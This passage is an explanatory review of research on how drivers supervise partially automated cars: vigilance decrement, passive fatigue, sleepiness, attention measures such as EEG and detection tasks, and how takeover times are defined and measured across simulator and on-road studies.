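# How drivers pay attention and take back control under partial driving automation

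## What the supervising driver has to do, and how researchers measure it

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed continuously while a human driver supervises. The driver must watch the road throughout and step in whenever the system meets something it cannot handle. Engineers call it Level 2, from the 0-to-5 scale maintained by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Carmakers sell it under names such as Super Cruise (General Motors) and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (Tesla). Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know whether drivers keep watching when they have little to do, and how well they take over when they suddenly have to.

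The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) that around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, put the share at about 28% of newly registered vehicles in 2024. One year of growth is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so the two counts probably use different definitions. In the United States, PARTS, a partnership of government and carmakers, reported in *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* that more than half of new vehicles had each of the two functions that Level 2 combines by 2023.

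Most of these systems require hands on the wheel and work mainly on highways, but newer ones relax one condition or the other. According to the IEA, 10% of cars sold in China in 2025 and 6% of those sold in the United States could drive hands-free under supervision. In November 2026, Mercedes-Benz won the first German approval for a supervised system that drives from door to door, including on city streets, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets*. DeMattia notes in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that this system still requires hands on the wheel, while the company's hands-free system will work only on approved highways.

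### One drive on the highway

Suppose a driver joins a highway, sets a speed of 108 km/h (30 meters per second) and switches on two functions. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the set speed and slows the car when needed to keep a gap behind slower traffic. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. With both on, the car is at Level 2. For the next twenty minutes, it follows the bends and adjusts its speed to the traffic without the driver using the pedals.

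The driver still has to watch the road, because the sensors may miss a ladder in the lane or misread a car that cuts in. The driver also has to monitor the system by checking its icons on the display and how the car is moving. Finally, the driver has to notice when the system is near a limit, for instance where roadworks have removed the lane markings, and steer or brake in time.

Sometimes the car warns the driver to take over. In a driving simulator, Nkusi and colleagues staged system limits at which a message and a sound warned the driver four seconds before the automation switched off. They also staged silent failures, in which the display still showed an active system, no warning came, and the car did not respond to the situation ahead. Silent failures are the main reason the driver has to keep watching.

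Responsibility stays with the driver throughout. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations commission behind many of the world's vehicle rules, states that Level 2 systems assist the driver and never replace them, so responsibility does not transfer to the system. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, even a driver who stops monitoring the road still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it.

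On a city trip with one of the newer systems, the driver has the same job but more to supervise. The driver enters a destination, and the car handles lane choice and intersections as well as speed and steering. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, write that the driver must watch the road, understand what the car is doing, and be ready to take control instantly if it hesitates or does something unexpected.

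### Why the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 matters

In its public chart of automation levels, SAE (2021) tells the Level 2 driver, "You must constantly supervise these support features." At Level 3, conditional automation, it tells the driver, "When the feature requests, you must drive." A Level 3 driver may therefore look away until the system issues a request. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, which drove the car in dense highway traffic at up to 95 km/h, gave ten seconds' notice. Few people owned a car with the system, and the IEA reports that Mercedes-Benz dropped it from its latest model update in early 2026.

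Laboratory studies test Level 3 far more often than Level 2. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, with 458 from Level 3 or higher and 62 from Level 2. The Level 2 averages were shorter (2.14 seconds against 2.80), and some difference remained after a statistical adjustment for urgency, type of warning and secondary task. But the experiments at higher levels more often included a takeover request, gave people something else to do, and allowed more time before a collision.

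Two features of that collection limit how well it applies to the cars people drive. Only 34 of the 520 cases involved no takeover request, although Level 2 drivers have to cope with failures that the car doesn't warn them about. Zhang and colleagues also left out studies that required a hand on the wheel during automated driving, as most Level 2 cars do. Their results therefore apply much better to drivers whom the car alerts during another activity than to drivers who were supposed to be watching all along.

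### Bainbridge's argument

Concern about the supervisor's job predates partially automated cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, first stated it clearly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

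Both are harder than they look. Operators lose manual skill when they don't use it, yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. They also need time to learn what the plant is doing, so an operator who has to act at once has very little information. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Monitoring is difficult too. On her reading of vigilance research, nobody can attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Her summary was that, by removing the easy parts, "automation can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult."

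This carries over unevenly to cars. Drivers still do much of their driving by hand, so their skills probably fade less than those of a plant operator who only monitors. Timing looks like a bigger problem in cars, because highway emergencies develop within seconds. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was usable where the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening, but she wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within a few seconds. She also suspected that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, might require the greatest investment in training. Car buyers get instructions and messages from the manufacturer, but UNECE concedes that its rules cannot guarantee that drivers review or understand them.

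### Four ideas about what is in the driver's head

Situation awareness means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a driver with situation awareness knows that a van is coming up in the left lane, so they won't be able to move left if the truck ahead brakes in the next few seconds. The control-room operators who arrived early were also building up situation awareness.

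A mental model is the driver's understanding of what the system does and where it stops working. A driver who has seen ACC slow behind moving traffic hundreds of times may conclude that it will brake for anything in the lane. Many older ACC systems do not respond to a vehicle that is already stopped, so that driver may wrongly expect the car to brake for the end of a traffic jam.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. A driver with well-calibrated trust lets lane centering work on a clearly marked straight, and gets ready to steer before roadworks. Nkusi and colleagues define overtrust as expecting more of a system than it can deliver. UNECE warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it to work correctly every time and to supervise it less, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation.

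Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which functions are on or who is controlling the car. It can arise easily. Under the UN regulation, a system in "on" mode may be active, or it may be in stand-by, where it produces no control output. If the lane markings fade, for example, lane centering may drop into stand-by while ACC keeps running. The car holds its speed and feels much as it did before, but for a moment nobody is steering. Even a driver with an excellent mental model of lane centering can miss the change, because knowing what a function does doesn't help the driver know whether it is running.

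### What researchers measure, and what slips past

Most studies of attention start by measuring the share of time that drivers look away from the road, using an eye tracker or video of the driver's face. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) cites a study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time in manual driving and 64% of the time with partial automation on. These percentages don't show how long each glance away lasts. A driver who looks away 36% of the time does so for 216 seconds in ten minutes, which could be 216 one-second glances or about 43 five-second glances. At 30 meters per second, the car travels 150 meters during a five-second glance.

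For that reason, researchers also report how long single glances last. The driver monitoring in Nkusi and colleagues' Munich simulator used both measures. It warned drivers when their gaze left the center of the road for more than five seconds at a stretch, or for ten seconds in total within any thirty-second period.

Neither measure shows whether the driver noticed what was visible. People can look straight at a clearly visible object and fail to notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. To test what drivers notice, Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator past roadside billboards for two stretches of about ten minutes, one by hand and one with automation, and then gave them a surprise test on which logos they had passed. With automation on, people were more likely both to look at the billboards and to recognize them afterwards. A gaze measure that records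 only whether drivers are looking inside or outside the car would have missed this attention to the scenery.

Sensors can easily detect a driver's hands on the wheel, but this is weak evidence that the driver is ready to intervene. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports experiments in which 106 drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable system for half an hour, until the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. They did not understand that they had to act, which cameras and steering sensors cannot detect. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring it requires can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind has wandered.

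Researchers study secondary tasks, meaning anything the driver does that is not part of driving, by recording everyday trips on video or by assigning tasks in an experiment. Counting phone use on video misses daydreaming. An experiment that gives every driver a tablet can show how using it affects a takeover, but not how often drivers would choose to use one.

Takeover time is difficult to define consistently. Under the international standard, it runs from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found that researchers define the start of manual driving in two ways. Some use the moment when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others use the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel.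 A driver may grab the wheel within a second and need two more to decide what to do, so the same event can yield two quite different times. The first definition is almost meaningless for a driver whose hands never left the wheel. In a silent failure, there is no takeover request, so the researcher has to choose when the critical event began.

Most takeover times are short, but some are much longer. Liang and colleagues point out that a system designed around the average therefore gives slow drivers too little time. Drivers can also take over quickly but badly, for example by swerving into the next lane in a panic.

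To judge the outcome, researchers often use time to collision (TTC), the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Suppose our car, still doing 30 meters per second, is 50 meters behind a truck doing 20, and ACC has not responded. The gap is closing at 10 meters per second:

TTC = 50 m ÷ 10 m/s = 5 s

If the driver starts to brake 2.5 seconds later, the gap has shrunk to 25 meters and the TTC to 2.5 seconds. With steady braking at 4 m/s², the TTC rises from then on, so the minimum TTC is 2.5 seconds. A driver who brakes just as hard but one second later starts with a gap of only 15 meters, ends up 2.5 meters from the truck, and reaches a minimum TTC of about 1.1 seconds. If that driver had braked twice as hard, the minimum would have been 1.5 seconds. Minimum TTC therefore depends on both how late people respond and how hard they brake. It also misses some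 dangers. Two cars traveling 5 meters apart at the same speed have no finite TTC, although any braking by the first would leave the second almost no time to respond. A car drifting out of its lane may also have no TTC, because there may be nothing in front of it to hit.

### Where the evidence comes from

In simulator studies, people sit in a mock-up car in front of projected traffic, where a crash can't injure anyone. Test-track studies use real cars on closed roads with staged hazards. In on-road experiments, participants drive an instrumented car on public roads, often with a researcher on board. Participants in field trials borrow a car for several weeks. Naturalistic studies record ordinary driving with cameras and sensors, without set routes or tasks. In surveys, owners report what they do and believe. Crash studies compare insurance claims or police reports for cars with and without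 a system.

A few groups produce much of this work. The AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute are best known for recording everyday driving, and Virginia Tech also has a test track, the Smart Road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, runs trials and surveys. Its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, analyzes insurance claims. In Europe, the University of Leeds and the Technical University of Munich do much of their work in simulators, and researchers at Delft University of Technology took part in both of the takeover-time reviews cited above.

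## Experiments on vigilance, fatigue and sleepiness

In the 1940s, the British scientist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small regular steps, and to report the occasional step of double length. The longer they watched, the more of these they missed. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare events the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reports that most of it happens within the first 15 minutes, and that performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. Mackworth's work is the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring.

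Driving differs from watching a dial in many ways. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic vigilance experiments, such as rare signals, an isolated observer and no feedback on performance. They looked for these features in 39 driving tasks that other researchers had used to study vigilance. On average, the driving tasks clearly shared only 36% of the features, and for another 46% the publications did not give enough detail to tell. Mackworth's results are a good reason to worry about drivers, because supervising automation on a highway looks similar to watching a dial, but researchers still have to test drivers with automation on.

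### What might cause the decrement

One explanation, known as resource theory, is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than people can restore it. If so, a driver who supervises conscientiously should miss more hazards as the trip goes on, and the decline should be steeper in traffic that needs a lot of checking. Rest or having less to check should help.

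The opposite explanation is underload, in which the driver has so little to do that they get bored and stop putting in effort. An empty highway should then be worse than a busy one, and giving the driver more to do should help. Young and Stanton proposed a version in which attentional capacity itself shrinks when a task demands little. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) describes one of their experiments, in which drivers with more automation had to look longer at a visual side task to answer it correctly. If Young and Stanton are right, a driver could respond badly to an emergency a few minutes after switching the system on, long before getting tired.

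A third possibility is mind-wandering, in which drivers turn to their own thoughts, perhaps to ward off boredom. If so, we would expect lapses, where a driver who usually responds normally occasionally misses something obvious while looking straight at it.

Passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from having too little to do, belongs to more than one of these explanations. McWilliams and Ward describe it as a depletion of resources under low demand, because keeping your attention on a dull task still takes effort. In one experiment they review, 184 people drove a simulator for 35 minutes, either by hand or with the option of using automation. People felt less engaged after the drive than before, and the drop was larger among those who used automation.

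Unlike passive fatigue, sleepiness depends on how much a person has slept, how long they have been awake and the time of day. A well-rested driver can develop passive fatigue in the middle of the morning and will probably recover by doing something more interesting, but a sleepy driver needs sleep. The two states are hard to tell apart by observation because both can cause heavy eyelids and slow reactions.

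### Forty minutes of watching for badly stopped cars

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton applied Mackworth's method to automated driving. Participants supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to the ones they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and distressing, as resource theory predicts.

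The team followed this with an experiment on 60 students, using nearly the same task. The car drove itself at 60 mph (97 km/h) along a straight road in fog, past other cars that had stopped at intersections. Most had stopped safely, but about one in nineteen stuck out 38 centimeters into the participant's lane, and the participant had to press a button on the steering wheel when they spotted one of these. Each stopped car was visible for a third of a second. One group saw a car every two seconds, or 1,200 in all, and another saw one every four seconds. The cars alternated predictably between the left and right sides of the road for half the participants and appeared on a random side for the rest.

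Detection fell between the first ten minutes and the second, then stayed roughly level. False alarms, where a participant pressed the button for a safely stopped car, fell too. Greater reluctance to press could explain both declines, so the researchers separated sensitivity (how well people could tell dangerous cars from safe ones) from bias (how willing they were to press). Sensitivity fell, and participants also became more reluctant to press. Some of the extra reluctance may have come from the practice drive, in which dangerous cars were nearly twice as common, but this can't explain the drop in sensitivity. DeLucia told Rice Magazine that the known difficulty of monitoring effectively over time extends to automated cars.

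The researchers concluded that overload was the likely cause, because participants did worse when cars came more often or in unpredictable places. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any theory predicts more mistakes on harder tasks. Resource theory also predicts that performance should fall more steeply over time when the task is harder. Detection dropped by 20% in the hardest condition and by 6% in the easiest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the easiest condition required a decision every four seconds, so participants were never close to underload. The frequent decisions may also explain why they reported high workload, whereas drivers in most other experiments report less workload with automation than without it.

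Neither experiment had a manual condition. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) added one, with the same 40-minute task, in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. According to the summary in *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), people detected fewer hazards over time in both modes, but only those with automation got worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. Jalal Eddine and colleagues say the manual drivers did not decline at all, but in both accounts the decline was worse with automation.

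These experiments can be criticized because pressing a button is not driving. They do not meet Cabrall and colleagues' definition of a driving task, which requires both the thing to notice and the response to belong to normal driving. A real hazard usually stays in view and gets bigger as the car approaches, so a driver who misses it at first may get a second chance. The driver can also ease off or move over slightly without being sure that anything is wrong. However, noticing a hazard does not guarantee a response, as *Automation Expectation Mismatch* showed with drivers who crashed into an object they were looking at. The button gives researchers the dozens of measurements per person that they need to follow attention through a drive, and they could hardly stage dozens of near-crashes instead.

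### Measuring attention through brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) can track attention when nothing is happening on the road. Electrodes on the scalp record small voltages, and researchers then calculate the signal's strength in different frequency bands. Alpha activity, at 8 to 12 cycles per second, is strong toward the back of the head when people close their eyes, and it weakens when they engage with what they see. Theta activity, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, is harder to interpret because, over the front of the head, it increases with both mental effort and mental fatigue.

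A second technique uses EEG to measure the brain's response to a particular event. Researchers play similar sounds many times and average the recordings that follow, which cancels out most of the unrelated activity. The result is called an event-related potential. It includes a peak, called the P3, roughly 250 to 400 milliseconds after a sound the person is listening for. A larger P3 suggests the person gave the sound more attention.

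Solís-Marcos and colleagues used this method to look for underload before fatigue could set in. Twenty people drove a simulator six times for five or six minutes, three times by hand and three times with partial automation, and pressed a button whenever they heard a high tone among low ones. They rated the automated drives as less demanding. The P3 was smaller during these drives, although an easier main task normally leaves more attention for the tones and should make it larger. This fits Young and Stanton's idea of shrinking capacity, but also a simpler account in which people make less effort when little is required of them. Participants got more than 98% of the tones right in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show that a smaller P3 would make a driver slower in an emergency. The P3 also got smaller from one drive to the next, whether or not automation was on.

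Vigilance declines more clearly on longer drives. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, Körber and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used a reaction-time task and eye measurements to track people during a partially automated highway drive in a simulator. Vigilance fell progressively, which they linked to passive fatigue.

Scanlon and colleagues compared an hour of manual driving with an hour of supervising automation. Their 28 participants wore a standard EEG cap and new soft sensors around the ear, which could one day be practical in a car. Alpha, theta and beta activity (beta is a faster rhythm) were all stronger with automation on, and participants' eyes were closed for more of the time. These measures also rose during the hour in both modes. The EEG changed before the eyes or steering did, and both sets of sensors detected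 the same effects.

This is good evidence that supervising a dull simulated drive makes people less alert than driving it. It is less helpful in explaining why, because the simulation's black sky may have made people sleepier and the measures can't cleanly distinguish sleepiness from boredom.

### Five production cars on the highway

The detection response task is a simpler way to measure attention. In one version, a device taped to the arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a button as soon as they feel it. Driving takes up part of the driver's attention, and the speed of the response indicates how much is left.

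In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) used both this task and EEG on real highways. The University of Utah did the study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by American motor clubs. Thirty people who had never used Level 2 automation each drove one of five cars from 2017 or 2018: a Tesla Model 3, Tesla Model S, Cadillac CT6, Volvo XC90 or Nissan Rogue. After training, they drove with and without automation on two interstates near Salt Lake City. I-15 is straight and busy, while I-80 winds through mountains. Participants then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks, with cameras running, before repeating the tests.

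The EEG showed no loss of arousal. Neither alpha nor theta activity differed reliably between manual and automated driving in either session. Alpha activity was about four times as strong when participants sat in the parked car with their eyes closed as when they drove, which indicates that the sensors were working. It was also slightly lower on the winding road, as we would expect if drivers paid more visual attention there.

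Response times did differ. The averages, in milliseconds, were as follows:

| Road and session | Manual | Partial automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-15 (straight), before the commutes | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| I-15 (straight), after | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| I-80 (winding), before the commutes | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| I-80 (winding), after | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Participants responded more slowly to the vibrations with automation on and missed slightly more of them. Strayer and colleagues had expected faster responses if automation made driving easier. They concluded that drivers paid more attention to the road under automation, leaving less for the vibrations. In support of this, responses do slow when people have more to do, averaging 354 milliseconds in a parked car and 450 while driving. After the weeks of commuting, the gap between driving with and without automation on I-15 had shrunk by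 more than half. The researchers took this to mean that drivers paid less attention to supervising the automation once they knew the car, at least on an easy road.

That reading is reasonable, but it depends heavily on one measure. If drivers had been working harder with automation, their theta activity should have risen too, and it did not. A slow response shows that the driver had little attention to spare for the vibration, but not why. Drivers will be slow to press the button whether they are watching the lane markings closely or are half asleep.

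Other researchers have interpreted slow responses as a loss of vigilance. Biondi and colleagues had people drive a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, both by hand and with Level 2 automation, and divided the detection task into eight consecutive periods. Performance got worse over time, and the decline was greater with automation. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* describes this as a deeper vigilance decrement that varied a good deal between the cars. The change over time makes a loss of vigilance more plausible here, since drivers have no obvious reason to watch the road more and more closely as a trip goes on. Strayer and colleagues averaged over each drive, so their results can't show whether their drivers' performance also declined over time.

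### When the driver is already sleepy

The Utah team did not let anyone drive who had slept less than six hours the night before. Many drivers would fail or barely meet that requirement, because nearly a third of Americans sleep six hours or less, according to *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving* (2021). The idea behind this NASA simulator experiment is that drivers may be short of sleep without feeling it, because steering and using the pedals keep them alert. The sleepiness then emerges once the car takes over those tasks.

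CleanTechnica's *NASA Finds What I Did* (2021) reports that people who supervised a simulated car were sleepier, less attentive and slower to react than people who drove it. Those who had slept less did worse in both roles, but supervising affected them more. This matters because tired drivers may be especially tempted to switch on the automation.

Ahlström and colleagues (2021) found something similar on a real motorway in Sweden. They compared manual driving with partial automation in the daytime, after normal sleep, and at night, when drivers were short of sleep. Automation made drivers slightly sleepier overall, but most of the sleepiness came from driving at night. Automation had little or no effect on alert drivers in the daytime. Passive fatigue may therefore be a fairly small problem for a rested driver on a trip of ordinary length, while automation combined with lack of sleep is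 more serious.

### Why the laboratory and the road may disagree

Strayer and colleagues list several other experiments on real roads that found no loss of alertness. McDonnell and colleagues saw no effect of automation on EEG, Lohani and colleagues saw none on heart rate, and Weaver and colleagues saw none on mind-wandering when they asked drivers about it during the trip. Strayer and colleagues suggest that danger keeps people engaged on a real road, whereas a mistake in a simulator has no real consequences.

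Danger probably explains part of the difference, but driving conditions also differ. Cabrall and colleagues found other traffic in 91% of the on-road driving tasks they reviewed but only 48% of the simulator tasks. Traffic gives the driver something to look at, and a real car moves and makes noise. Drivers on their own trips can also turn up the radio or stop for coffee, which experimenters usually don't allow.

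Novelty is another possible explanation. People who have never used automation may watch it closely because they don't trust it yet or because they find it interesting. The Utah project was designed to test this, and the smaller gap on I-15 after six to eight weeks suggests that novelty has some effect. But even then, the EEG showed no sign of drowsiness.

The length of the drives may matter just as much. Each drive in the Utah experiment included about 200 vibrations, so it lasted roughly 10 to 17 minutes, whereas Scanlon's participants spent an hour in each mode. The Utah participants also stopped between drives so that a researcher, who rode with them throughout, could check the electrodes. They had to respond to a vibration every few seconds, which might have kept them awake. A fair comparison would test rested drivers who drive alone on a quiet highway for an hour, without having to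 respond to vibrations.

Biondi and colleagues found effects in real cars, as did Ahlström and colleagues, so the problem is not limited to simulators. How long people drive, how much is going on around them and how well they have slept seem to matter most.

### Attempts to keep drivers alert

Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, tested whether an occasional distraction helps bored drivers stay vigilant. They gave one group occasional tasks related to driving, another group occasional tasks unrelated to it, and a control group neither. Vigilance declined least in the group with unrelated tasks. This is hard to explain by underload alone, because the driving-related tasks should then have helped too, or by resource depletion alone, because an extra task should use up resources. Mishler and Chen conclude that drivers both run down their resources and disengage, and that a short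 change of activity relieves them.

In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information*, Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) tested spoken versions of road sign messages. Their 39 participants steered a simulated car while it controlled its own speed, which is Level 1, one step below partial automation. Electronic signs over the road sometimes displayed an instruction to take full control. When the car also played the message aloud, participants responded 158 meters before the sign on average, compared with 67 meters when they had to read it. Much of this gain is unrelated to alertness, because the audio began 250 meters before the sign, when the text was still too far away to read.

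The researchers also tested whether speech kept drivers alert between messages by measuring how quickly they braked when the car ahead slowed down. Each participant drove once with spoken messages and once without. People who had the messages on their first drive braked faster on both drives than people who had them on their second, in about 1.8 seconds compared with 2.15, but the messages made no difference to braking within either group. The effect of the messages might have lasted into the second drive, but the two groups also differed in their tendency to mind-wander before the experiment, which could explain the result just as well. The EEG results partly supported an alerting effect, but participants reported about as much mind-wandering with the messages as without them.

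Greenlee and his colleagues have suggested rest breaks and limits on where automation can be used, in line with their view that drivers are overloaded. Mishler and Chen's short breaks have experimental support and are easier to fit into a trip, but drivers would have to take them while still responsible for the car, and the system could miss a hazard during one.

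## Experiments on how long drivers take to resume control

Even a wide-awake driver needs time to take over. Researchers have measured this time in well over a hundred experiments, mostly since 2015 and almost all in simulators. Most of the experiments tested Level 3 systems, so timing usually starts with a takeover request. The driver's time budget is the time from that request until the car would hit an obstacle or the automation would reach some other limit.

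### A typical experiment

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!”*, describe an experiment whose methods many later researchers copied. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator, where the car drove itself along a three-lane freeway at up to 120 km/h. They told participants beforehand that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it issued a request to take over. Participants did a visual task in 30-second bursts on a tablet or a screen in the center console.

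About 14 minutes in, the vehicle ahead suddenly moved into the middle lane, revealing a crash that blocked the right lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the instrument panel. The crash was five seconds away for half the participants and seven seconds away for the rest. They could brake to a stop or steer into the middle lane, which was empty, but they had to look to know that.

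A driver resuming control looks up from the other task to the road, puts their hands on the wheel, decides what to do and then steers or brakes. *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) reports that people typically look at the road in less than a second, have a foot on the brake after about 1.5 seconds, and touch the steering wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. The steps overlap, because a driver can take in the scene while reaching for the wheel.

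When participants in the BMW simulator had five seconds to respond, they braked after 2.06 seconds on average and steered after 2.27. With seven seconds, they braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65. They used at least half of the two extra seconds before braking or steering, which left the rest for the maneuver. Another group drove the same road by hand with no warning. In the five-second version, they responded after about 1.2 seconds, but that average covers only four people and excludes one who acted before the crash came into view.

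### When the clock starts and stops

The answer depends heavily on where the timing ends. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. Some drove by hand, some supervised the automation, some read on a tablet and some played Tetris on it. These are the times by which 90% of the Tetris players had reached each stage after the request:

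| Stage | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

A carmaker could truthfully say that these takeovers took either 4 seconds or 15 seconds. The late glances matter because a driver who has switched off the automation without checking the mirror may not know what is behind the car.

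Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reviewed 71 papers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* to see how common each end point is. Researchers timed drivers until the automation was off in 30 papers, until the first maneuver in 25, and until a hand or foot reached the controls in 14. Those who timed the first maneuver used different thresholds for it, from 0.25 to 10 degrees of steering and from 0.036% to 10% of the brake pedal's travel. A very low threshold may count a hand settling on the wheel as a maneuver, while a high one misses a gentle correction.

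The starting point for measuring takeover time can also vary. Suppose an obstacle comes into view three seconds before the takeover request, and the driver brakes one second after the request. The takeover took one second if the driver was responding to the request, but four if they were responding to the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies with this ambiguity.

Published average takeover times leave out the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time. In the Tetris experiment, the car stopped by itself if the driver did not take over within ten seconds, and this happened with some drivers.

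### What 129 studies found

For their 2019 meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues searched for studies in English and German up to the end of 2018. They kept those that reported a mean or median time from a request or critical event to the driver's braking, steering or pressing a button. The 129 studies had 4,556 participants in total. The 520 takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. One of the shortest came from an experiment in which participants' only task was to brake when they saw a red stop sign.

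The team analyzed these data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as with and without a handheld device, and averaged the differences. Everything else in the experiment stays the same, so this is good evidence of cause and effect, but each comparison drew on only 4 to 17 studies. They then correlated 18 features of the experiments with all 520 takeover times. This uses much more data, but experiments that differ in one way usually differ in others. Last, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the effects of several features at once and allows for takeover times being generally shorter in some studies than in others.

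The table compares the differences within experiments with the model's estimates. A plus sign means a slower takeover.

| Change | Within experiments | Model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to deal with | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Request includes a sound | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
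| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not included |

The figures for sound and traffic within experiments are less certain than the rest because they come from five studies or fewer. Sound was compared with visual-only requests, which people can easily miss if they are looking elsewhere. Vibration helped as much as sound. The design of the alert otherwise mattered little, and alerts that pointed toward the hazard did not make drivers any faster.

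The model's effects look smaller partly because its baseline takeover time is short, at 2.15 seconds. This baseline is for a Level 3 driver who is doing a visual task with free hands, hears a takeover request, has eight seconds or less before a collision and has no traffic to deal with. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, each change in these conditions multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed amount. Holding a device multiplies it by 1.26, other traffic by 1.20 and a situation without urgency by 1.59. A driver holding a phone in traffic, with no urgency, would therefore take about 5.2 seconds.

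Researchers disagree about whether thinking or moving takes up most of the time drivers need to take over. Zeeb and colleagues gave 89 people an emergency takeover after about 26 minutes of automated driving, and sorted them by how they had divided their gaze between the road and a secondary task. Those with the riskiest gaze patterns responded later and more often did the wrong thing, but they were physically ready to drive as soon as the others. The researchers concluded that takeover time depends mainly on thinking. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment of their own in which moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. Both could be right, because someone with empty hands can reach the wheel while still working out what is going on, but someone holding a tablet has to put it down first.

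Practice effects are a problem across the literature. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people were tested in more than one condition, so many of the takeovers were not their first. On the road, a driver may go months without an urgent takeover, and the first one will probably be slower than the published averages suggest.

Only five of the studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four companies reported from their own vehicles, which took 1.14 seconds on average. The drivers were probably trained staff who expected trouble, so this doesn't show that ordinary drivers are faster on the road than in simulators.

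People also vary much more than these factors can explain. Gold, Happee and Bengler built a model from 753 takeovers in six simulator experiments, all with the same two crashed cars blocking the lane. The model included the time budget, traffic density, practice, lane and the driver's age. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), it had an adjusted R² of 0.43, so it accounted for less than half of the variation.

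### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

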